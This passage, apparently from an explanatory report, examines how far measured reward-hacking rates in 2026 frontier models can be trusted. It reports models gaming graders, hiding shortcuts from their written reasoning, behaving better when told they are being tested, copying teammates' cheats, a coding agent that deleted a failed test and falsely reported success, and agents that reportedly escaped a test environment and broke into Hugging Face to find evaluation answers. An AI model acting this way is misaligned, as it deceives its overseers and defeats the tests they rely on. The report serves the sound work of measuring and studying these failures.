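But reward-seeking can also grow without an increase in hacking. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) also examined o3's capability training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were graded or overseen, even on tasks where the length of its reasoning hardly changed. On a set of alignment tests, the share of responses in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI observed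 across all training environments remained very low.

A developer who tracked only successful hacks would have seen almost no change during that part of training, although the model was becoming more responsive to its grader. This limits what we can conclude from the lower hacking rates of late 2026. Repairing an environment removes the reward for hacking there, so a reward-seeking model would hack less without becoming any less reward-seeking. It might still hack wherever it found a new gap.

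Later training can also change behaviour a great deal. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3's rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% in the released version, and the share of its responses that reasoned about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had only stopped writing such reasoning down. In another test, which used an impossible coding task, the share of responses with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

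### How much cheating do the measured rates miss?

Google reports that in one training run of Gemini 4 Argon, the penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement and missed this rise.

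In a related accident, Anthropic trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, because of several misconfigurations that it traced and fixed around the time of the April freeze. Anthropic doesn't report any effect on measured hacking. Still, hacking rates that depend on what a model writes about its actions are less trustworthy than rates based on the actions themselves, such as edits to a test file.

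Models may also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took the shortcut more often, and the added line had little effect on it, lowering the rate from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes these results, which came from a few days' work, as very tentative.

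Anthropic's own audits suggest that this sensitivity is increasing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card gives little idea of how the choices changed, so nobody can use these figures to correct a hacking rate.

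A model that rarely cheats in one setting can cheat often in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A benchmark that runs each agent alone would miss most of this cheating.

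Serious cases also continued through 2026. InternetUA reported that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang and colleagues at Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted an integration test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the project's integration tests. Repeating the count on sessions with newer models would show whether the improvement in benchmark scores extends to ordinary use.
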